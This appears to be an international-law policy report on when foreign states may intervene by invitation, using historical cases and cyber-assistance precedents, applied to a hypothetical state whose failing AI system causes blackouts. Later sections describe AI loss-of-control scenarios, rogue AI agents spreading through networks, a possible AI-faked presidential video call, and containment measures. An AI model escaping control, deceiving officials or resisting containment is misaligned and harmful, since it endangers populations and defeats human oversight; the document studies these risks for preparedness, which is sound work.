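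Most of these soldiers are outside the Council's mandate. A UN spokesman said on 3 November that the mandate and UN monitoring covered about 200 Salvadorans (EconoTimes' *U.N. Says About 200 Salvadoran Personnel in Haiti Fall Under GSF* (2026)). The rest appear to depend on the prime minister's consent. His cabinet approved a "cooperation agreement" with El Salvador only on 17 November, more than two weeks after the troops reached the capital (Jamaica Observer's *Haiti formalizes security agreement with El Salvador following troop deployment* (2026)). The agreement is good evidence that the government wanted the soldiers by then. The call is weaker evidence of consent before that, because outsiders cannot check exactly what Fils-Aimé agreed to or whether he approved the first hundred soldiers before they came.

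Lindstrom and Cooper (2026), in *Bukele's Troops in Haiti*, criticise the deployment for entrenching a security model outside legal constraints and UN safeguards. Thousands of Haitians marched in support of the soldiers on the day the cabinet approved the agreement, which is understandable given how little the authorised force had achieved. But the lack of a shared mandate causes practical problems. In early November the senior American diplomat in Port-au-Prince warned Fils-Aimé by text message that Salvadoran forces had nearly killed members of the Gang Suppression Force, a claim El Salvador denies.

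If Saint-Louis is right, or if Fils-Aimé loses power, the 200 Salvadorans under the mandate can stay until it expires. The others would need the agreement of whoever governs next, and their position would be doubtful until someone was governing.

### Fox's count of invited interventions

Somalia and Haiti could be exceptions. The American legal scholar Gregory Fox counted invited interventions to find out how the Security Council usually responds to them. His chapter *Invitations to Intervene after the Cold War* (Kritsiotis, Corten and Fox, 2023) covers 44 interventions in conflicts under way between 1990 and 2016.

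Fox took his cases from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish database of armed conflicts. He kept those in which a state had sent troops to help one of the warring parties and excluded wars between states. Each conflict had to concern control of the government or of territory and cause at least 25 battle deaths in a year. Fox and his assistants then recorded whether the Council, the General Assembly, three regional organisations and seven states had each approved of the intervention, disapproved of it, or done neither.

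The Council reacted to 36 of the 44 interventions. It approved of 18, condemned 10 and took no clear position on the other 8. Its response depended heavily on whom the troops were helping:

| Whom the foreign troops helped | Cases | Council approved | Council condemned | No clear position or no reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government against rebels | 16 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| A government against terrorist groups | 14 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
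| Rebels against a government | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| A leader or government claiming an electoral mandate | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

These figures fit neither general rule well. The Council condemned three of the operations against rebels, which would have been lawful if governments could always invite help. It also approved six others, which the abstention rule would have prohibited. The Council's record on terrorism is much more consistent, which supports the purpose test.

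Some of Fox's coding is open to question. The Uppsala data do not record invitations, so he relied on a project member's assurance that the party receiving troops had always consented to them. The only two approvals in the bottom row are Sierra Leone and Yemen. Fox counts Sierra Leone as an approval, although he acknowledges that the Council never mentioned the British operation there in a resolution or presidential statement. He counts Yemen as well, where the Council backed President Hadi but did not explicitly support the bombing.

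Fox concludes that the Council's judgment is increasingly taking the place of the older rules. Both rules took shape during the Cold War, when the Council was usually deadlocked and states needed a simple rule they could apply themselves. If the Council now decides who the government is and whether its helpers may stay, states have less need to argue about effective control or the threshold of civil war. He would also treat the Council's decisions as evidence of customary law, because under Article 24 of the Charter it acts on behalf of all UN members.

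Olivier Corten accepts that the Council has become central but regards its decisions as specific to each case. His caution seems right for emergencies. The Council's approval of French help for Mali's interim president does not authorise a state to enter a neighbouring country whose president is missing. Fox is more convincing on the narrower point that once the Council has said who speaks for a state, other governments have little left to dispute.

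Fox's survey also offers less evidence about missing governments than about weak ones. The American-led force in Somalia in 1992 did not join any warring party, so it falls outside his criteria, and Haiti's request came too late for the survey. The closest case he discusses is Somalia in 2006, when Ethiopian troops fought for a transitional government that controlled very little of the country. The Council passed up several opportunities to condemn them, which Fox interprets as tacit approval. But an intervening state cannot be sure the Council will stay silent until after it has sent in troops.

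### The veto and the wait

Fox acknowledges that the Council was deadlocked over Crimea and Syria, but he considers such cases a distinct minority. But deadlock is most likely where a permanent member or its ally has something at stake, which could easily be true in an AI crisis. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI systems, and either country might object to foreign engineers taking apart a data centre that holds one of its companies' models.

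A request can reduce the risk of a veto even when the person making it has weak authority, and the resulting authorisation can in turn support the request. China and Russia had doubts about both Haitian missions but only abstained. A veto would have been harder to defend when Haiti's own authorities were asking for help.

Delay was the larger problem in Haiti. Henry made his request on 7 October 2022, but no state offered to lead the force until Kenya did in late July 2023. The Council voted nearly a year after the request, and the Kenyan court case and the search for money took up much of the next nine months. The first members of the force arrived more than twenty months after the request.

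American marines could land in Somalia ten days after Boutros-Ghali's letter because the United States had offered troops before the Council voted. The Council can act within days, but it has no army and has to wait for volunteers. El Salvador did not need a vote or volunteers, and its soldiers were driving through Port-au-Prince two days after Bukele's call with Fils-Aimé.

### The example state's request from a deputy director

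Suppose that nobody in the example state's line of succession can be reached. The deputy director of the energy ministry's grid department drives across the border with a signed letter asking for the forty specialists and 150 soldiers. She is too junior to admit soldiers or open the bank servers, so the letter is more useful as evidence than as an invitation. The neighbour and the example state's ambassador to the UN should take it to the Security Council and ask for an authorisation that lists the sites, covers both the specialists and the soldiers, expires within weeks and ends sooner if a competent national authority withdraws it. The Council would have to find a threat to international peace. That is harder to show after four days of blackouts than after a famine, but the danger of the AI system spreading to other countries' networks would strengthen the case. The neighbour should assemble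 the team at the border before the vote, since finding volunteers afterwards could take months. If a permanent member vetoes the plan, the neighbour could still send generators and medicine and advise the deputy director's engineers by radio, but the soldiers would have to wait until it found someone entitled to invite them.

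## Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Grenada and Ukraine: disputed or manufactured invitations

Everyone accepted that Ariel Henry had asked for foreign police in Haiti, but some doubted that he could speak for the country. In Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968, Grenada in 1983 and Ukraine in 2014, the request itself was also in doubt. Each time, the intervening state cited an invitation from inside the country, and most of the states that voted on the matter at the UN sided against the intervening state.

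### Hungary, 1956

Protests in Budapest on 23 October 1956 turned into an armed revolt against the communist government, and Soviet tanks entered the city that night. Ernő Gerő, the party leader, had asked for them by telephone. The Soviet leadership also wanted a written request, and András Hegedüs signed one several days later. By then Imre Nagy had replaced him as prime minister, but Hegedüs dated the request 24 October. Many Hungarians blamed Nagy for the tanks, and he had to deny publicly that he had sent for them. The written request became public only when Soviet archives opened after the Cold War.

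On 1 November Nagy announced that Hungary was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, and asked the UN to help defend its neutrality. János Kádár, a member of his cabinet, disappeared that evening, and Soviet officials flew him to Moscow. Before dawn on 4 November, as Soviet forces attacked Budapest, Hungarians heard on the radio that Kádár had formed a new government and asked the Soviet army for help. Nagy broadcast that the troops were attacking to overthrow the lawful government. Kádár reached Budapest three days later under Soviet escort.

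On the same day that the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution, the General Assembly called on it to withdraw from Hungary, by 50 votes to 8 with 15 abstentions. A UN committee then heard 111 witnesses, and in 1957 the Assembly endorsed the committee's finding that Soviet intervention had imposed the new government on Hungary. For years the Assembly neither accepted nor rejected the credentials of Kádár's delegates, who still took their seats.

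### Czechoslovakia, 1968

Five hardliners in the Czechoslovak communist party opposed the reforms of its leader, Alexander Dubček. Vasil Biľak, Alois Indra, Drahomír Kolder, Antonín Kapek and Oldřich Švestka signed a letter in Russian asking the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to intervene by every means he had and to keep the letter secret. Biľak passed it to the Soviet side during a summit in Bratislava on 3 August, reportedly in a public lavatory.

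Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops invaded on the night of 20 August. The Soviet news agency announced that Czechoslovak party and state leaders had asked for help but did not name them. Most of the party leadership replied that the president, the prime minister, the speaker of parliament and Dubček had known nothing about it. The five names remained secret until July 1992, when Russian President Boris Yeltsin gave the Czechoslovak government a copy of the letter.

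Nobody is known to have forced the five to sign. The Soviet Union later put pressure on people who did have authority. Its troops took Dubček and his colleagues to Moscow, where all but one signed a protocol accepting Soviet terms. That autumn Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union concluded a treaty that let Soviet troops stay. *Coercion of a Representative of a State*, a legal commentary, lists the Soviet pressure on the Czechoslovak negotiators among possible cases of coercion.

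Ten of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to condemn the invasion, but the Soviet Union vetoed the draft resolution. The Czechoslovak foreign minister, who had been abroad when the troops arrived, told the Council that his government had not asked for them. After the Moscow talks, Czechoslovakia asked the Council to drop the subject.

### Grenada, 1983

Maurice Bishop, who had taken power in Grenada in a 1979 coup, lost it to a rival faction of his own party in October 1983. Soldiers killed him on the 19th, and a military council imposed a curfew. Sir Paul Scoon, the governor-general, was the main official remaining from the old constitutional order. He represented Grenada's head of state, Queen Elizabeth II. American troops landed on 25 October with small contingents from Caribbean countries.

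Scoon's letter asking the prime minister of Barbados for help is dated 24 October. He later said that he had made the request orally before the landings and signed the letter only after American troops had freed him. Until then, the military council had confined him to his residence. President Ronald Reagan did not mention Scoon when he announced the operation, and the letter became public over the following days. Scoon told an interviewer that he had asked for outside help, not an invasion. In 1984 a British parliamentary committee still found the timing and nature of his request mysterious.

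The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution criticizing the intervention in Grenada. On 2 November the General Assembly voted 108 to 9, with 27 abstentions, to deplore the intervention. The British government, which might have expected to hear from the queen's representative, had advised Reagan against the operation.

### Ukraine, 2014

President Viktor Yanukovych fled Kyiv in February 2014 after months of protest and the shooting of demonstrators. On 22 February parliament voted 328 to 0 to remove him, without completing the constitution's impeachment procedure. Russian soldiers without insignia seized the regional parliament in Crimea on 27 February. Yanukovych told reporters in Russia the next day that military action would be unacceptable.

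On 3 March Russia presented the UN with a statement by Yanukovych. *The Yanukovych Letter* (Grant, 2015) dates the statement to the same day. Writing as "the legally elected President of Ukraine", Yanukovych asked Vladimir Putin to use Russia's armed forces to restore order and protect the people. No threat against him is known, but he was a fugitive who depended on Russia for shelter. A month later he told journalists that he had been wrong to invite the troops.

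Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea, and on 27 March the General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. Grant places a heavy burden of proof on any state that claims an invitation. He also denies that Russia was responding to an earlier intervention, because the "influence of Western countries" that Yanukovych complained of was far from the core meaning of "intervention".

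### Authority, timing and freedom

Wippman, in *Military Intervention, Regional Organizations, and Host-State Consent* (1996), notes that critics called the invitations in Hungary and Czechoslovakia manufactured or coerced, and questioned whether those who issued the Grenada invitation had the authority to do so. Governments did not use these cases to attack the rule that a state may invite foreign troops.

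The Czechoslovak letter is the clearest case of an invitation made without authority. Real party officials wrote it before the invasion and apparently meant what they wrote, but they acted behind the backs of the president and the government, so they could not consent for the state. Scoon had a better claim to authority because he held a constitutional office and no lawful prime minister was left to advise him. But a governor-general normally acts on ministers' advice, and Bishop had suspended the constitution in 1979. Yanukovych's claim depended on whether he was still president, and the flawed procedure used to remove him gave him an argument that he was. That argument was weak by 3 March, when he was in Russia and another government was running the ministries in Kyiv.

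Hegedüs, Scoon and Yanukovych all signed after foreign troops had begun to act. A late signature may record an earlier oral request, as Scoon said his did, but a false date makes the document unreliable evidence. Lieblich would demand a high standard of proof for any consent given after troops have moved, because a government with a foreign army already on its soil may feel unable to refuse. Petra Perišić adds, in *Intervention by Invitation*, that states have sometimes defended retroactive consent as necessary when people were in imminent danger, but without settling the point.

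The Soviet Union helped to create the Kádár government that invited it to intervene, so even a flawless request, signed before the attack, would have shown only what Moscow wanted. A state cannot remedy this fault, although it can remedy a late signature by producing witnesses to the earlier conversation, and doubtful authority by getting confirmation from someone more senior.

A government in serious trouble can still make a convincing request. In 1964 President Julius Nyerere of Tanganyika asked for British troops after mutinous soldiers took control of his capital. Wippman records that the operation drew little comment at the UN. Nyerere was the elected leader, he stayed in his country, and he openly took responsibility for the request.

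### Who may bind a state

Treaty law has detailed rules on who can speak for a state. Under Article 7 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can commit their state to a treaty by virtue of their office. Anyone else normally needs "full powers", a document from the competent authority that names the person and the act, unless the states' practice or other circumstances show that the states did not intend to require one. An ambassador's post carries the authority to agree the wording of a treaty with the host state, but not to bind the home state to it.

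Under Article 8, an act by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. The five Czechoslovak officials fell under this rule. Later confirmation solves the problem for a treaty about future trade, but it does less when troops have already crossed a border, because approval after the fact only waives the state's complaint.

These rules identify offices but not who holds them, so they don't help to choose between two presidents or to decide whether a president who has fled is still in office. They also concern real officials who exceed their powers, not forgers. A forger would fail both parts of a test for consent in general that Wippman quotes from the jurist Roberto Ago: the person's will must count internationally as the state's, and the person must be competent for the particular case.

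### Defects of consent, and who must have caused them

An authorised official may still give consent that does not count. The United Nations convention lists five defects, which differ in who has to be at fault:

| Defect | Who must have committed the wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Error (Article 48) | Nobody | The mistaken state may invoke it |
| Fraud (Article 49) | Another negotiating state | The deceived state may invoke it |
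| Corruption of a representative (Article 50) | Another negotiating state, directly or indirectly | The victim's state may invoke it |
| Coercion of a representative (Article 51) | The article names no particular wrongdoer | The consent has no legal effect |
| Coercion of a state (Article 52) | Whoever threatened or used force in breach of the UN Charter's principles | The treaty is void |

An error counts only if it concerns a fact or situation that was an essential basis of the state's consent. A state cannot rely on an error that it helped to cause or that the circumstances should have alerted it to. The International Law Commission left out errors of law because allowing them would make treaties too easy to escape, according to its commentary on the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), which became the convention.

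Fraud covers false statements and any other deceit that leads a state to agree to something it would otherwise have refused. The deceiver must be a negotiating state, so lies by a rebel group, a company or an AI system fall outside Article 49, although they may cause an error under Article 48. Corruption has the same limit, since the International Law Commission required a link between the bribe and the other state. The Commission also excluded small courtesies to a negotiator.

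Coercion of a representative means pressure on the official as a person, such as a threat to hurt a relative or to ruin a career by exposing a private indiscretion. The standard example is President Emil Hácha of Czechoslovakia, whom Hitler and his ministers threatened through the night in Berlin in March 1939 until he signed away his country's independence. They also threatened to bomb Prague, which was coercion of the state. *Coercion of a Representative of a State* adds that a treaty signed by a negotiator under duress survives if a free parliament must still ratify it, because the final consent was free. An emergency request for troops usually requires no later approval, so coercing one official can be enough to obtain it.

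A state that discovers an error, fraud or bribe and carries on as before loses its right to complain. This rule does not apply to coercion, because the victim may still be too afraid to object. The cabinet of a country with foreign troops on its soil should therefore object promptly once it learns that someone misled it.

### Whether treaty rules govern a telephone call

The convention covers written agreements between states that international law governs. Many requests for troops are less formal. In July 1958 President Camille Chamoun of Lebanon appealed to the American embassy for armed support, and marines landed the next day. Lieblich recounts that nobody had told the Lebanese army and the American ambassador had to hurry to the beach to stop the two forces from fighting.

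An exchange of letters may be enough to make a treaty. The International Court of Justice held in 1994 that even the minutes of a meeting can be a treaty if they record commitments the parties accepted. Lieblich suggests that the letters between President Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam and President John F. Kennedy in December 1961 might qualify, because Diem asked for help to win the war and Kennedy promised it for stated purposes. By the same reasoning, a one-sided appeal such as Yanukovych's probably would not qualify.

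Lieblich thinks the choice of category matters less than it seems. Article 3 of the convention preserves the legal force of unwritten agreements, and customary law applies to them. He considers it beyond dispute that, under customary law, the intervening state must keep within the terms of the agreement and coercion makes the agreement void. He is less definite about the other customary rules. The International Law Commission's commentary *State responsibility* fills much of this gap, since it takes the treaty rules as guidance and accepts that the same defects can invalidate any consent.

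The convention is best treated as guidance, because some of its procedures do not suit an invitation. It gives the other side at least three months to object to a claim of invalidity, except in cases of special urgency, whereas a state can tell foreign troops to leave at any time. Because the state can end its permission so easily, a defect in the invitation matters mainly for what the troops did before anyone noticed it.

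### What a state should check before it sends anyone

A state that receives a request to intervene must first confirm who sent it. This was not the main problem in 1956 or 1968, but it has become much harder since. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, took a video call from someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious when the caller asked politically loaded questions that were out of character. An impostor who asked more plausible questions might have deceived him for longer. This matters because a foreign minister is one of the three officials whose statements can bind a state.

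A familiar face on a video call is therefore weak evidence of who is speaking. The receiving state should contact the supposed sender through a channel it chooses, ideally by sending a diplomat who knows the person. A handwritten note carried across the border by a trusted courier may be stronger evidence than a clear video call. Ambassadors can help confirm the sender's identity, but they cannot consent on behalf of a missing president.

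The state should next ask other senior officials whether they know of the request. Brezhnev could have learned within minutes that Dubček's government did not support the five letter-writers. If colleagues cannot be reached, their silence is not a denial, but it is a reason to ask for less. The state should also find out where the signatory is, who controls the building, and whether anyone can speak to the signatory alone.

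The helping state can easily prove when it was invited if it lodges a copy of the request with the UN or a neutral government before its troops move. If publicity would endanger an official whom armed men are holding, as Scoon might have argued, the copy can stay sealed for a few days. The document should carry its true date and record the true time of any earlier oral request. The helping state also needs to warn the local army and police, so that its soldiers do not have to explain their presence when they arrive.

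### Whether an honest mistake excuses the helper

Article 69 of the convention offers some protection to a helping state that checks carefully and is still deceived. Acts that a state performed in good faith before anyone invoked a treaty's invalidity do not become unlawful merely because the treaty was invalid. If kidnappers threatened a president's family to make him invite a neighbour, and the neighbour knew nothing of it, Article 69 might protect what its troops did before anyone invoked the invalidity. The party responsible for the fraud, corruption or coercion gets no such protection, so the Soviet Union could not have used Article 69 for an agreement that its own threats had produced.

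This helps only where a treaty, or something close to one, was made. When an invitation is forged, the state never consented, so there is no consent to treat as defective. A state deceived into intervening can't rely on Article 48 either, because that article lets a state escape its own mistaken consent but doesn't create consent on another state's behalf.

The helper's position also depends on what it should have known about the signatory's authority. The commentary in *State responsibility* refers to "ostensible authority", meaning the authority someone appears to have. A state that lets an official act as its spokesman may have to accept the consequences when others believe him. That argument could protect a helper who relied on a real minister acting beyond secret limits on his authority. It is much weaker for a fabricated call, because the victim state did nothing to make the impostor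 seem authorised. It might be stronger if the call came over a channel that the state had promised to keep secure.

The International Law Commission's articles recognise six circumstances that can make an otherwise wrongful act lawful: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. Honest mistake is not among them, though lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake can excuse a state that uses force in self-defence, and a deceived helper could make a similar argument. The safer view is that entry on a forged invitation is unlawful even if the helper acted in good faith. Other states should still consider that good faith when deciding how to respond and whether to call the entry aggression, but only if the helper stops and withdraws as soon as it learns the truth.

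### A video call from the example state's president

On the third day of the crisis in the example state, the neighbour's prime minister receives a video call. The caller looks and sounds like the president, mentions a private dinner the two leaders once shared, and asks for 150 soldiers by nightfall. The government's telephones and official email are down. The failing AI system has handled the president's correspondence, which could mention the dinner, so the neighbour should try to find the president rather than treat the call as an invitation. It can send a diplomat by road to look for him, ask the example state's ambassador to help identify him, and move the soldiers to its own side of the border while it waits. If the diplomat finds the president and speaks to him alone, the president can sign a paper request that names the sites, the tasks and the end date, and the neighbour can lodge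 a copy with the UN before anyone crosses. If the constitution requires parliament's approval, the soldiers should wait for that too. If the neighbour sends them on the strength of the call alone, and the president turns up the next morning and denies having made it, the soldiers have entered without consent. They should then stop work and leave unless he asks them to stay.

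## Costa Rica and Albania: inviting foreign technical teams after a cyberattack

A government whose computers have failed will probably want engineers before soldiers. Costa Rica and Albania invited in foreign technical teams in 2022, after hackers shut down large parts of their public services. Nobody disputed who governed either country, and the foreign teams used no force. The open legal questions were therefore the narrower ones of which officials may let foreign teams into a state's networks and what those teams may do there.

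### Costa Rica, 2022 and 2024

In April 2022 Conti, a criminal gang reportedly based in Russia, broke into the servers of Costa Rica's finance ministry and used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The tax filing and customs clearance systems went down, and the country's foreign trade chamber estimated losses of $125 million in two days. At the end of May a second gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which had to switch off its digital medical records. CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, an entry in a database hosted by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, counts 27 public institutions among the targets.

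The attack came during a change of president. Carlos Alvarado, the outgoing president, refused to pay and said the attackers wanted to "threaten the stability of the country in a transition situation", according to The Record's *Costa Rica's new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack*. His successor, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he took office. The decree, published three days later in the official gazette, La Gaceta (2022), put the Presidency in charge of planning, directing and coordinating the response. Its articles do not mention foreign teams, but from then on foreign helpers knew which office to ask for permission.

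Spain, the United States, Israel and Microsoft helped Costa Rica. Spain's national cryptology centre lent its expertise, and Costa Rica received donated licences for MicroClaudia, a program that protects computers against ransomware, according to the Council of Europe's *Costa Rica, breve reseña sobre el incidente, tratamiento y respuesta*. The United States, Spain and private companies also supplied software and "indicators of compromise", digital traces that help defenders recognise a particular attacker. Jorge Mora, then the country's director of digital governance, said this "blocked Conti a lot", QCostarica reported. This kind of help raises few questions of consent, because a state can receive a list of suspicious addresses without giving outsiders access to its own systems. However, the help was not enough to restore services quickly, and the health platforms were down for about two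 months.

Who asked for help is clearer in a later case. In November 2024 ransomware hit RECOPE, the state oil company. RECOPE told the government, and the science and technology ministry sent its own experts and contacted the US State Department. Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace, spoke to Costa Rica's president within hours. A small team of American officials and private contractors was working in San José about 36 hours after the request. Over roughly ten days it expelled the attackers, restored data from backups and got the systems running again, at a cost of around $500,000, according to The Record's *Costa Rica refinery cyberattack was first deployment for new US response program*.

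A ministry made this request, but the president's call with Fick would have made it hard to claim later that the ministry had acted alone. Sending civilians also avoided the need for the legislature's approval, which Costa Rica's constitution requires before foreign troops enter the country.

### Albania, 2022

Iranian hackers attacked the Albanian government's systems in mid-July 2022. The government soon brought in Microsoft's incident response team to lead the investigation (Microsoft, 2022). The hackers struck again in September, and the United States then sent about two dozen people from the Cyber National Mission Force, part of the US military's Cyber Command. The team went home before the end of the year, according to The Record.

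U.S. Cyber Command's *Committed Partners in Cyberspace* (2023) describes the terms on which an American team worked in Albania. For three months the team worked alongside Albanian staff and searched only the networks that Albania had chosen and opened to it. The team looked for intruders and weak points and reported what it found, but left the Albanians to remove the threats. It also needed Albania's permission to take the findings back to the United States and share them there. Albania could therefore have kept the team out of its tax records, for example, or let it study the attackers' tools without letting it take copies home.

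This account is the visiting force's own publicity. A spokesperson would not tell The Record which kinds of networks the team had examined, and outsiders cannot check how closely the team kept to the terms. The account quotes the heads of two Albanian agencies, one that runs the state's information systems and one that supervises cybersecurity law, but it does not name the official who issued the invitation.

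Fick complained that other American teams "cannot fix what they find". This restriction also protects the host, because a team that only looks is less likely to break anything and needs narrower permission. But a look-only team is enough only if local engineers can do the repairs, and in the example state they cannot.

The members of such a team may be military personnel. In late 2021 Cyber Command sent sailors and marines to search Ukrainian networks "with the consent of Ukraine". Cyber National Mission Force's *Before the Invasion* (2022) calls this its largest deployment of the kind up to then. Searching a network is not a use of force, whoever does it, but a host whose constitution restricts foreign troops should expect a dispute over whether the restriction applies to the team.

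### Moldova, October 2026

Between 19 and 23 October 2026, attackers made about 11 million requests to Moldova's digital public services and extracted data linked to some 750,000 identification numbers (Antoniuk, 2026, *Moldova investigates possible foreign involvement in major government cyberattack*). They most likely used AI, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa (*Predsjednica Moldavije sazvala sastanak o bezbjednosti nakon masovnog sajber napada*). The government stopped the extraction itself, checked 82 services and disconnected 30 of them as a precaution. Prime Minister Vasile Tofan later told Euronews (2026) that he suspected a state was behind the attack.

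On 28 October Tofan said that Moldova had asked partners in Estonia for expertise. It had also asked foreign partners for help getting access to AI models that are not open to the public, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Moldova a cerut ajutorul partenerilor externi pentru a face față atacurilor cibernetice* (2026). Requests like this may become common. This kind of help doesn't require any foreigner to enter the country, but a model that examines a government's code may send what it reads to a company's servers abroad. The official who accepts the help should therefore specify where the model will run, which systems it may read and whether it may change anything.

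At the same cabinet meeting, Tofan announced the dismissal of the head of the Electronic Governance Agency. Her removal would not have ended any permission she had given a foreign team, but her successor could have withdrawn it.

### Whether remote access without consent breaches sovereignty

Foreign engineers do not use armed force, so the legal limits on their work come from the host state's sovereignty and the ban on intervention. Under every view of the law, another state's officials need permission to work at a data centre in person, but states disagree about whether officials need it to log in from their own country.

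Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts positions on one state's unauthorised access to another's systems into three groups. France and the African Union hold that any such access is unlawful, even if it does no harm. For Japan, most Western states and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study by legal experts, lawfulness depends on whether the access caused physical damage, disabled something or interfered with functions that belong to government. Britain does not accept that a separate rule of sovereignty has yet formed, and relies on the ban on intervention. The United States has avoided committing itself, but Kurosaki places it with Britain.

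If the neighbour logged in to the example state's payment system without permission to see what the AI system was doing, the African Union would call this unlawful. Japan probably would not, as long as the neighbour only looked. Switching the system off would stop pension and tax payments, which is a breach under Japan's approach too. Britain's position is harder to predict, because unlawful intervention normally involves coercion, and shutting down a system that nobody controls does not obviously force the government to do anything.

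Kurosaki expects customary law to move towards the strict view, partly because states now want protection for their own AI models. A thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, without disrupting the original, so a test based on effects would miss the theft. The prediction is plausible, but custom depends on what states do as well as what they say, and the states with the strongest cyber forces have an interest in keeping the rules loose. A careful neighbouring state would ask before accessing any of the other government's systems, which would satisfy all three groups.

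Under disaster law, a state that cannot cope with a disaster should seek outside help, according to both the Institut de Droit International and the International Law Commission. *Artificial Intelligence and Humanitarian Assistance* (Veber 2024) notes that the Institut counts man-made accidents of technological origin as disasters, so a blackout caused by an AI system could qualify. But the Commission explains that the duty to seek help does not oblige a state to accept it, so a neighbour cannot treat that duty as permission to enter.

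### Officials who may agree, and companies that own the servers

In a 2006 judgment in a case between the Congo and Rwanda, the International Court of Justice observed that ministers with technical portfolios may bind their state on matters within their field, though it found the Rwandan justice minister's statement too vague to do so. Costa Rica's science ministry acted for the state in much this way when it contacted the US government in 2024.

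A sensible working rule is that an official may allow foreigners to do whatever the official could lawfully order local staff to do. Under this rule, the head of an agency that runs government servers could let a foreign team inspect and repair them, but could not let it cut off a province's electricity, because the agency head could not normally order that. No treaty contains this rule, and a helper should still ask to see the law or decree that gives the official those powers.

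Under international law, consent must come from the state, not from the company that owns the equipment. If the foreign company that supplies the example state's AI system gave its passwords to the neighbour, the neighbour would still lack the state's consent. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime makes a narrow exception for its parties. Article 32 lets the authorities of one party access data stored in another if the person entitled to disclose the data agrees, but it would not allow them to shut a system down.

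A state that consents to foreign help may also still need the company's cooperation. Its government may have emergency powers to override a contract on its own territory, but it cannot order engineers in another country to explain how the model works. If the company runs a copy of the model in that country, shutting it down is up to the authorities there.

### What an AI loss of control might require

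The hackers in Costa Rica and Albania wanted money or revenge, and defenders could expel them with familiar methods. An AI system that is itself the intruder may be harder to remove. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, concludes that firewalls and malware detection remain essential but may not be enough. Containment could fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The study also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without one, a government may argue about whether it has an emergency while its networks fail, and ask for help too late.

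Another RAND team tried out the decisions in an exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). The team ran the same two-hour scenario four times, beginning in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 participants each time. Current or former American officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's networks.

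The players would prepare for a wider conflict with China if it was behind the attack, but they would need its help to lock down networks if a rogue AI system was responsible. They thought it would be very hard to do both. A country in the example state's position has a similar problem, because the neighbour it asks for engineers may have sabotaged the system.

In all four runs the players doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They did not know which systems were most at risk, and they would have needed cooperation from the companies that build and run them, some of which were foreign. They could still agree on some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. In one run they noted that the AI agents had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications, so even organising help would require separate, trusted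 channels.

These findings are better evidence of what experienced people feel unprepared for than of what would work. All the players had roles in Washington, and nobody played a small country deciding whether to let the Americans in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports a similar complaint from a separate simulation in April 2025, in which one participant said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the events they had faced.

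Ross Gruetzemacher offers the start of a plan in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which grades containment measures by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures shut down groups of data centres and cut networks. Class 2 measures switch off power and production on a wide scale, accepting catastrophic harm to prevent something worse. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly. Against a system that resists, he prefers deliberate steps, with more senior people authorising each one.

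Containment only stops the damage from growing. The team then has to remove the threat, because reconnecting a network that still holds a hidden copy of the system would undo the containment. Removal could take far longer than the ten days the Americans spent at the Costa Rican oil company, and could include searching privately owned computers and phones.

Gruetzemacher sets the geopolitical questions aside, noting only that dealing with a system entrenched across borders will take "either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". An invitation is one way to coordinate, but his classes do not indicate who should issue it or how much it should cover.

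### One permission for each step in the example state

Humanitarian law has a useful model for inviting foreign technical teams. Veber distinguishes a state's strategic consent, which lets an aid organisation into the country, from operational consent, which covers a particular kind of aid in a particular area. In Yemen, the World Food Programme had consent to deliver food, but this did not cover its plan to identify recipients by fingerprints, iris scans or facial recognition. It suspended some food aid in 2019 after a dispute over the plan.

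Suppose the example state's cabinet invites the forty specialists, and the minister responsible for the data centres signs a permission to inspect the first one and disconnect it from outside networks. The specialists do so on Friday, then discover that the second data centre has taken over the first one's work and is still cutting power to some districts. It uses the same software and passwords and is at least as dangerous, but the minister's permission names only the first data centre. The table applies Gruetzemacher's classes, on a much smaller scale than he had in mind, to what the specialists might want to do next. The last column lists the officials a cautious helper would look for, though no rule specifies who they must be.

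| Step | Likely cost to the country | Whose agreement the specialists should have |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a data centre | Foreigners see confidential records | The head of the agency that runs it |
| Disconnect one data centre (Class 0) | Some ministries lose their official correspondence | The responsible minister |
| Disconnect both and cut parts of the national network (Class 1) | Bank transfers stop and many telephones fail | The cabinet |
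| Switch off the national power grid (Class 2) | Water pumps stop and hospitals run short of fuel | The president and cabinet, and parliament if it can meet |
| Take a copy of the AI model abroad to study it | The neighbour gains the company's technology and perhaps the state's data | The cabinet, and the company unless the law overrides its rights |

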